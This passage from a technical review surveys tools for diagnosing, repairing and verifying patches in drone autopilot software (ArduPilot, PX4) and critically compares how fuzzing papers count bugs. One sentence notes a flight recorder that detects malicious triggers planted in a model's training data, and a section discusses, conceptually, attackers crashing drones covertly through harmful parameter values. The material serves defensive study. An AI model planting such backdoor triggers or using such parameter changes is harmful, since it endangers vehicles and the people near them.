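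The team selected the bugs and already knew where they were, which makes the ten-out-of-ten result less conclusive. A person also has to find the fault within the listed code. In seven of the ten cases, that meant noticing that a check was missing.

MAYDAY needs the source code, and its logging must be in place before the accident. It assumes that the controller design is sound and that the log survives the crash. It does not cover broken hardware, false sensor signals or memory errors. On a real quadcopter, the extra logging made individual tasks take 8% to 170% longer, but all still met their deadlines. Half an hour of flight produced up to 1.3 gigabytes of data.

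*FIRA* (Huang, Oygenblik and colleagues, 2026) presents a more recent tool, a flight recorder for drones that use machine learning. According to Georgia Tech, it reconstructs a timeline without the drone's source code, and in tests on several drones it distinguished cyberattacks from environmental and mechanical causes. It can show whether someone planted a malicious trigger in a model's training data, whereas MAYDAY looks for mistakes in control code.

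Language models can also analyze the logs. In *LLM-Agents Driven Automated Simulation Testing and Analysis of small Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2025), an analysis agent identified sensor failures in all seven flight logs. Since every log contained a failure, the test does not show how often the agent would report a healthy sensor as faulty. The agent identified the failing component, which is much easier than finding a faulty line of code.

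### PGPatch: repairs from policies

Once developers know what went wrong, they can use PGPatch, which Kim, Ozmen and colleagues published in 2022, to write some of the code changes automatically. A user supplies one set of inputs that triggers the bug and a policy that the software should obey. The policy can come from PGFUZZ or be a simple "if … then" statement.

PGPatch matches the terms in the policy to variables and functions with similar names and confirms the matches in a simulator. It then chooses one of five repairs: disable a statement, check a parameter's range, correct a condition, add a missing condition, or reuse an existing check in another part of the flight. Finally, it writes and tests the code.

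When its battery runs low, an ArduPilot drone should return home if it is more than 2 metres away and otherwise land where it is, but a bug made the code compare the distance with an adjustable waypoint radius. PGPatch first replaced the radius with the number 2. But the software stored the distance in centimetres, so the code treated a drone 1.5 metres from home as 150 away and still sent it home instead of landing it. When the test flight failed, PGPatch divided the distance by 100, which fixed the bug. Unit corrections like this one fixed 20 patches that would otherwise have failed.

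The team reports that PGPatch fixed 258 of 297 logic bugs (87%) in ArduPilot, PX4 and Paparazzi. In its own manual review, the team found no wrong patch that had passed the tool's tests. Of the 39 bugs PGPatch did not fix, 23 needed a new feature, eight needed a new variable, loop or function, four needed an outside library, and four needed other complex changes, such as new formulas.

The 87% applies only to bugs that the team had selected as recent, reproducible in simulation and suited to one of the five repairs. In a separate sample of 1,257 ArduPilot and PX4 bugs, only 33.7% were suited to any of those repairs. PGPatch fixed 77 of the 94 selected bugs that came from the projects' own histories (82%). If it fixed the same share of the suitable bugs in the wider sample, it would repair about 28% of that whole sample. When the team ran PGPatch with PGFUZZ on Paparazzi for a day, PGPatch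 fixed six of the 12 new bugs found.

Most of PGPatch's 258 successful repairs were simple. In 179 of them, the software had failed to check a parameter's range or had used the wrong one, and PGPatch took the correct range from the documentation. This method repairs implementation bugs but not specification bugs, where the documented range is itself unsafe.

A wrong policy causes the same problem. PGPatch rejects a policy that contradicts an existing one, but if the wrong policy contradicts none, the tool may change correct code to match it.

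Writing policies is easier than writing patches. In a study with 12 experienced users and six developers, participants wrote an average of 4.6 correct policies for five bugs, but two correct patches. They took 2.6 minutes per policy and 31.7 minutes per patch. The comparison is biased toward policies, because participants received a list of terms to choose from, and the times exclude the 12.5 minutes PGPatch then needs to create a patch and the almost three hours it needs to test it.

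A more recent paper, *RoboDx* (2026), covers both diagnosis and repair for robot software in general.

### When a repair makes something else worse

PGPatch accepts a patch only if the original inputs no longer trigger the bug, the bug does not return in other missions or surroundings, and the patch does not harm the vehicle's other functions or performance. It checks these conditions by flying ArduPilot's standard test missions and running PGFUZZ on the repaired software.

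Developers' patches do not always meet these conditions. Four of the bugs in MAYDAY's test set already had a fix, but it checked the gains only before takeoff, so it missed changes an operator made in flight. In *PatchVerif*, Kim, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) found 345 patches in the histories of ArduPilot and PX4 that developers had later called faulty.

One of these patches fixed a problem that sometimes made rovers speed up when they should not have. It made the rover hold a constant speed, but the rover then no longer slowed down for corners and, at high speed, left its planned path. Developers took about three months to notice because their standard test used the default speed, at which a rover can take the corner safely. PGPatch uses the same tests, so it could have missed the fault too, unless PGFUZZ happened to find it.

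PatchVerif looks for such side effects by flying the old and the new software on the same missions. It first uses names in the patch to work out which physical quantities the change affects, much as ADGFUZZ does with assignments. It then looks for inputs that run the patched code, and varies them to make the two versions behave as differently as possible. The size of the difference is

*D* = |Δ*time*| + |Δ*battery*| + |Δ*position error*| + |Δ*instability*|,

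where Δ is the change from the old version to the new one. PatchVerif also checks for unexpected states, such as a sensor failure or a change of flight mode.

A difference alone does not make a patch faulty. A new command that tells a drone to wait will lengthen its mission, for example. PatchVerif therefore ignores some measurements, depending on what the patch does:

| The patch… | What PatchVerif compares |
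|---|---|
| changes the vehicle's speed | Position error, stability, unexpected states |
| adds a feature | Position error, unexpected states |
| concerns the environment, such as wind or terrain | Unexpected states |
| does none of these | All five properties |

If a patch fits several rows, only the properties common to all of them count. A classifier trained on 80 correct and 80 faulty patches then decides whether the remaining differences indicate a fault.

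The rover example shows why this selection matters. With the faulty patch, the rover finished its mission sooner, which looks like an improvement and can offset the larger position error when the classifier evaluates the patch. When the team made PatchVerif use all five properties for every patch, it missed four more faulty patches and raised five more false alarms. It did even worse with mission time alone, missing 24 of the 80 faulty patches and raising 14 false alarms.

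However, a patch for flying in wind could make a drone drift much further off course, and because of this selection, PatchVerif would ignore the drift unless an unexpected state followed.

The team then tested 1,000 recent patches of unknown quality. PatchVerif flagged 117, and the team counts 115 as faulty. Developers had acknowledged 103 and fixed 51 when the paper appeared. Sixty of the 115 introduced memory errors and 55 introduced logic bugs. One patch with a logic bug added support for circular geofences but caused one avoidance algorithm to drive the vehicle forward while another drove it back, so it never finished its mission.

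Two of the researchers read all 1,000 patches and found six faulty ones that PatchVerif had missed, including some that affected only displays or data storage. There may be more, since a fault that is hard to find in simulation can also be hard to see in code. The team says 74 of the 115 bugs can occur on a real drone, but it based this on whether the drone's software contained the faulty code and did not fly the drone to confirm it.

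PatchVerif cannot detect a fault that is also in the old version, because the two versions will fly alike. It also cannot test code for physical devices in simulation, which ruled out 137 of the 1,137 patches the team first collected. Testing each of the remaining 1,000 takes about an hour.

One of the two false alarms came from a simulator that wrongly let a sailboat without a motor hold its position in a current. The other came from a patch that made a drone less accurate at following routes with both curved and straight sections. PatchVerif measured the larger error correctly, but ArduPilot's developers had made that change on purpose.

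## What counts as a bug and how bug counts compare

Researchers and developers can disagree about whether a drone's software has a bug even when they agree on what the drone did, and they often disagree about unsafe settings. If a drone crashes because its software accepted a bad value from a user, the fault could lie with the missing check or with the user. This judgment affects how many bugs a testing tool can report and how many of them developers will fix.

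### Who is responsible for an unsafe setting

In the forum threads *Valid range for some parameters* and *Valid range check*, users ask the ArduPilot and PX4 projects to check or narrow the ranges of settings that can make a vehicle lose control. The damage can be serious, although the ArduPilot user calls this "a minor issue". In *Crash*, another ArduPilot user describes an aircraft that took off automatically with its minimum throttle set far too high. It could not steady itself, rolled over and hit the ground. The user later repeated the flight in simulation and confirmed that the software gave no warning, although the new value was far from the old one. The user accepted full responsibility but proposed a fix.

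Developers often object that they cannot know what is safe on someone else's vehicle. In *Is it possible to remove or restrict the setting of MPC_THR_HOVER?*, a PX4 user asks for limits on a throttle setting that can cause a crash. The reply was that it is "somewhat expected that bad things can happen" if someone applies unreasonable values in flight, and that a tighter limit would bring complaints from owners of overpowered drones, which need low values. ArduPilot's maintainers gave Wang, Zheng and colleagues, who built ADGFUZZ, a similar reason for leaving some bugs unfixed. The lowest usable motor signal depends on the model of electronic speed controller, the part that drives a motor, so one fixed limit could be wrong for many drones.

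Even the published ranges are not firm limits. In *How to handle suggest parameters outside of range?*, an ArduPilot user received an out-of-range warning for a value that a calibration program had suggested. A forum contributor also gave tuning advice that went outside the ranges. Rejecting all out-of-range values would therefore block some that users have good reason to try. Staying within the ranges does not guarantee safety either. In *Safety Concerns about Lacking Complete Configuration Validataion in Program*, a PX4 user reports simulated crashes caused by combinations of settings that were each within the documented range.

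The argument about different vehicles does not apply to values that no vehicle can use. In *Checking valid ranges of parameters*, a discussion in another autopilot project, one comment says that PID gains have "no obvious limit", but a later one suggests at least requiring them to be above zero. Developers can be receptive to such cases. In *Some memory bugs*, a user reports that certain zero values make ArduPilot's antenna-tracking software divide by zero, and the person replying thanks the user and suggests filing an issue. ArduPilot's *Dev Call May 30, 2022* (2022) records a discussion of unusable motor settings in Plane. Copter already had a check for them, and one developer wanted the software to correct them automatically.

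Developers also object to the extra code and memory that parameter checks need. A developer of robot navigation software writes in *User misconfiguration of parameters may cause instantaneous crashs* that checking every parameter for every possible misuse would double the size of the code. Comparing each value with a fixed minimum and maximum is much less work, but ArduPilot's developers told Kim, Ozmen and colleagues that even this could take up too much memory. ArduPilot's developers had patched or planned to patch only 8 of the 79 PGFUZZ bugs they acknowledged, while PX4's developers had patched or planned to patch all 27 of theirs. However, most of the ArduPilot bugs were software crashes caused by out-of-range values, and few of the PX4 bugs were of this kind.

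The software could warn the user about a value instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. A warning would leave the choice to the user and might have prevented the takeoff crash. The PX4 user who asked about the throttle setting also suggested blocking changes to it during flight, which would still let owners of unusual drones choose their own value on the ground. The same rule would be harder to apply to controller gains, which operators sometimes need to adjust in flight after picking up a load.

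### Whether an attacker needs these bugs

Security researchers add that someone could deliberately choose a harmful value. Kim and colleagues, who built RVFuzzer, consider two attackers, an outsider who imitates the ground station and a dishonest operator who cannot change the autopilot's code. Changing parameters would be enough to trigger 120 of the 156 bugs (77%) that PGFUZZ found.

Kim and colleagues argue that crashing a vehicle without attracting attention is harder than it sounds. This is their reply to the objection that anyone who can change parameters can probably also send commands, and so could stop the motors or fly the vehicle away. The autopilot rejects many dangerous commands, and its controllers compensate for some others. One ordinary-looking parameter change leaves little trace, and the crash can look like an accident. A dishonest operator could claim to have followed the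 documentation.

Kim, Ozmen and colleagues admit that other attacks remain possible. For instance, an operator working alone could hijack the vehicle by changing its route. They exclude openly destructive commands from their study because monitoring software could recognise and block them.

The claim that these attacks are hard to detect is more convincing for some bugs than for others. An operator can say they followed the documentation only if the documented range is itself unsafe, which is true of 26 of RVFuzzer's 89 bugs. The other 63 involve values outside the documented range, which monitoring software could flag by checking them against the published limits. The claim is plausible but unproven, because neither team tested whether an operator or a monitoring program would notice a harmful change.

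ArduPilot's maintainers told Wang, Zheng and colleagues that security belongs in the communication link or in other systems around the autopilot. The researchers call this a "cognitive bias", which seems unfair, because authenticating messages would stop an outsider from sending either a bad parameter or a command to stop the motors, whereas a range check stops only the bad parameter. But authentication doesn't prevent mistakes by authorised operators, and PX4 leaves it off by default. Range checks are therefore easier to justify as protection against mistakes than against attackers. The researchers themselves present ADGFUZZ mainly as a quality assurance tool.

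### What developers confirmed

The next table shows what each team had reported when its paper appeared. Developers may have fixed more bugs since then.

| Tool | Reported | New | Confirmed or acknowledged | Patched | Who confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer (2019) | 89 | 87 | 8 | 7 | Developers |
| PGFUZZ (2021) | 156 | 156 | 106 | 9 | Developers |
| ConTest (2025) | 253 | 58 | 54 | not given | "Vendors" |
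| UAVConfigFuzzer (2026) | 14 | 5 that RVFuzzer missed | 14 | not given | PX4 maintainers |
| ADGFUZZ (2026) | 87 | 78 | 16 | not given | ArduPilot developers |
| IMF (2026) | 105 | 105 | 105 | not given | Two experts, not the developers |

The numbers in the fourth column do not all mean the same thing. Developers acknowledged 106 bugs found by PGFUZZ, of which they had patched 9, planned to patch 26 and did not intend to fix the other 71. According to Zhou and colleagues, PX4's maintainers agreed that the UAVConfigFuzzer findings needed either a patch or clearer documentation, so some may never lead to a code change. The ADGFUZZ paper describes its 16 bugs as "confirmed for fixing" in one place and as under consideration in another. The summary of *ConTest* does not make clear whether the 54 acknowledged bugs are all among the 58 new ones. Liang and colleagues report no response from developers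 to IMF's findings.

A low bug count can have several explanations. Kim and colleagues say that developers were still reviewing most of the bugs RVFuzzer found, because each one needs testing across many vehicle configurations and environments.

For ADGFUZZ, Wang, Zheng and colleagues list the developers' response to every bug. Sorting the list by whether the team reproduced the bug on a real vehicle gives a clearer picture than the total of 16:

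| | Developers considering a fix | Pending | Developers not considering a fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduced on a real vehicle (45) | 14 | 26 | 5 |
| Seen only in simulation (42) | 2 | 3 | 37 |

Developers declined to fix 42 bugs, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of repair and the developers' view of security. The table suggests a simpler reason for most of these refusals, since 37 of the bugs had appeared only in simulation. Many of the 37 involve settings that a real vehicle does not have. The other five affect real vehicles, and all concern extreme calibration values for motion sensors. The developers had not yet decided whether to fix most of the bugs reproduced on real vehicles.

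### Why the totals do not rank the tools

ConTest's 253 reported bugs and UAVConfigFuzzer's 14 cannot be compared directly, partly because teams count different things. Wang, Dong and colleagues credit RouthSearch with helping to find three bugs, although it also found thousands of unsafe combinations of gains. UAVConfigFuzzer's 14 findings are parameters, each with at least one unsafe value. In RVFuzzer's total, one parameter can count as two bugs, so its 89 bugs involve only 63 parameters.

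ADGFUZZ counts bugs by input and symptom. If the same missing check affects several similar settings, such as the three axes of a sensor, each setting counts as a separate bug. The paper's list combines 24 such bugs into six rows, and counting each row once would reduce the total from 87 to 69. The same inputs can also count more than once if they cause different symptoms. For example, one pair of settings is listed once for a fall to the ground and again for a departure from the route.

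The total of 87 bugs matches the list, but the paper's breakdown by number of inputs adds up to 89. The list appears to contain 76 bugs with one input, 10 with two and one with three, so the mistake is probably in the breakdown.

The choice of oracle matters even more. PGFUZZ and ADGFUZZ both count software crashes, which RVFuzzer and IMF do not look for. Leaving them out changes the order of the tools, and counting only the bugs that developers patched or said they might fix changes it again:

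| Way of counting | RVFuzzer | PGFUZZ | ADGFUZZ | IMF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 89 | 156 | 87 | 105 |
| Without software crashes | 89 | 66 | 41 | 105 |
| Patched, planned or under consideration | at least 7 | 35 | 16 | not given |

PGFUZZ has the highest total in the first row, but IMF and RVFuzzer have higher totals in the second. Older tools have an advantage in the third row because developers have had time to respond, and the counts there also depend on how willing each project's maintainers are to add range checks.

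The teams also tested different software for different lengths of time, from 24 hours per vehicle type for ADGFUZZ to eight days for RVFuzzer. A later tool cannot find bugs that developers have already fixed, but it may find new ones in code added since then.

Direct comparisons can avoid some of these problems, depending on how researchers make them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues compared the 87 bugs found by their tool, ADGFUZZ, with PGFUZZ's published bug reports and found eight in common. They conclude that PGFUZZ could not detect the other 79. But a bug can be missing from the older reports because PGFUZZ's run ended too soon, its developers excluded that input, or the code has since changed. The same reasoning would imply that ADGFUZZ could not detect about 95 of the 103 bugs PGFUZZ had reported in ArduPilot, if the published reports cover them all.

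The ADGFUZZ paper does not compare ADGFUZZ with RVFuzzer, on the grounds that RVFuzzer could not detect the bugs ADGFUZZ found. But in 2019 RVFuzzer had already found at least one of those 87 bugs, an ArduPilot lean limit that can be too tight for strong wind. Kim and colleagues reported their new bugs to the developers at the time, and ArduPilot's developers were considering a fix when the ADGFUZZ paper appeared in 2026.

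Running two tools on the same version gives better evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared UAVConfigFuzzer with RVFuzzer's search method this way, and Wang, Dong and colleagues gave RouthSearch and PGFUZZ the same gains, rules and time. These results still apply only to the inputs the teams chose. For example, RouthSearch did better on PID gains, but that does not show that it could find the missing parachute checks that PGFUZZ found.

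### What tools find and what projects fix

A tool can find many bugs that rarely trouble anyone. Studies of past bugs offer a way to check, because they show which problems people reported and developers repaired. Wang, Zheng and colleagues examined all 819 ArduPilot issues with the label "BUG" from January 2015 to January 2025. After removing compilation errors, display failures and other unrelated issues, they had 207 semantic or logic bugs, which they sorted by the change that fixed them:

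| Fix | Bugs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Add or remove logic | 111 | 53.6% |
| Correct an assignment | 58 | 28.0% |
| Change a function call | 16 | 7.7% |
| Change a return type or numerical unit | 11 | 5.3% |
| Change a default value | 11 | 5.3% |

The team uses the 28% to justify a tool that focuses on assignments. It says that missing inputs caused the rest, and that these bugs are nearly impossible to reproduce because developers found and fixed most of them during development. The table does not support this explanation, because it shows only how developers changed the code, not what triggered each bug or when someone found it. More than half of the fixes added or removed logic, so a tool that looks for missing conditions could be at least as useful.

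ADGFUZZ's results also match its motivation only loosely. Many of the 87 bugs it found occur because the software accepts an extreme value, and the natural fix is to add a range check. In the team's classification, that fix would probably count as added logic instead of a corrected assignment.

PGFUZZ's results differ from the issue history in a similar way. Of its 156 bugs, 125 (80%) came from documented ranges that were too wide or that the software did not enforce, and only 31 from features that were missing or did not work as intended. Fuzzers can easily change many settings, so they find many bad values. Drone pilots are more likely to keep most settings near their defaults and to notice when a feature fails.

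Issue histories have their own bias, however. If developers consider unsafe values the user's responsibility, they may not label such reports as bugs, and the problem will look rarer than it is. Owners who blame a crash on a bad setting may never report it. The study also covers only ArduPilot.

An earlier study by Wang, Li and colleagues, *An Exploratory Study of Autopilot Software Bugs in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2021), included PX4 and lists incorrect parameter limits as a bug category, so the problem appears in the projects' own records as well as in fuzzer output. Timperley and colleagues also found many bugs in ArduPilot's history that appeared only with a particular configuration. In those cases, though, the setting could be reasonable and the fault could lie in the code that used it.
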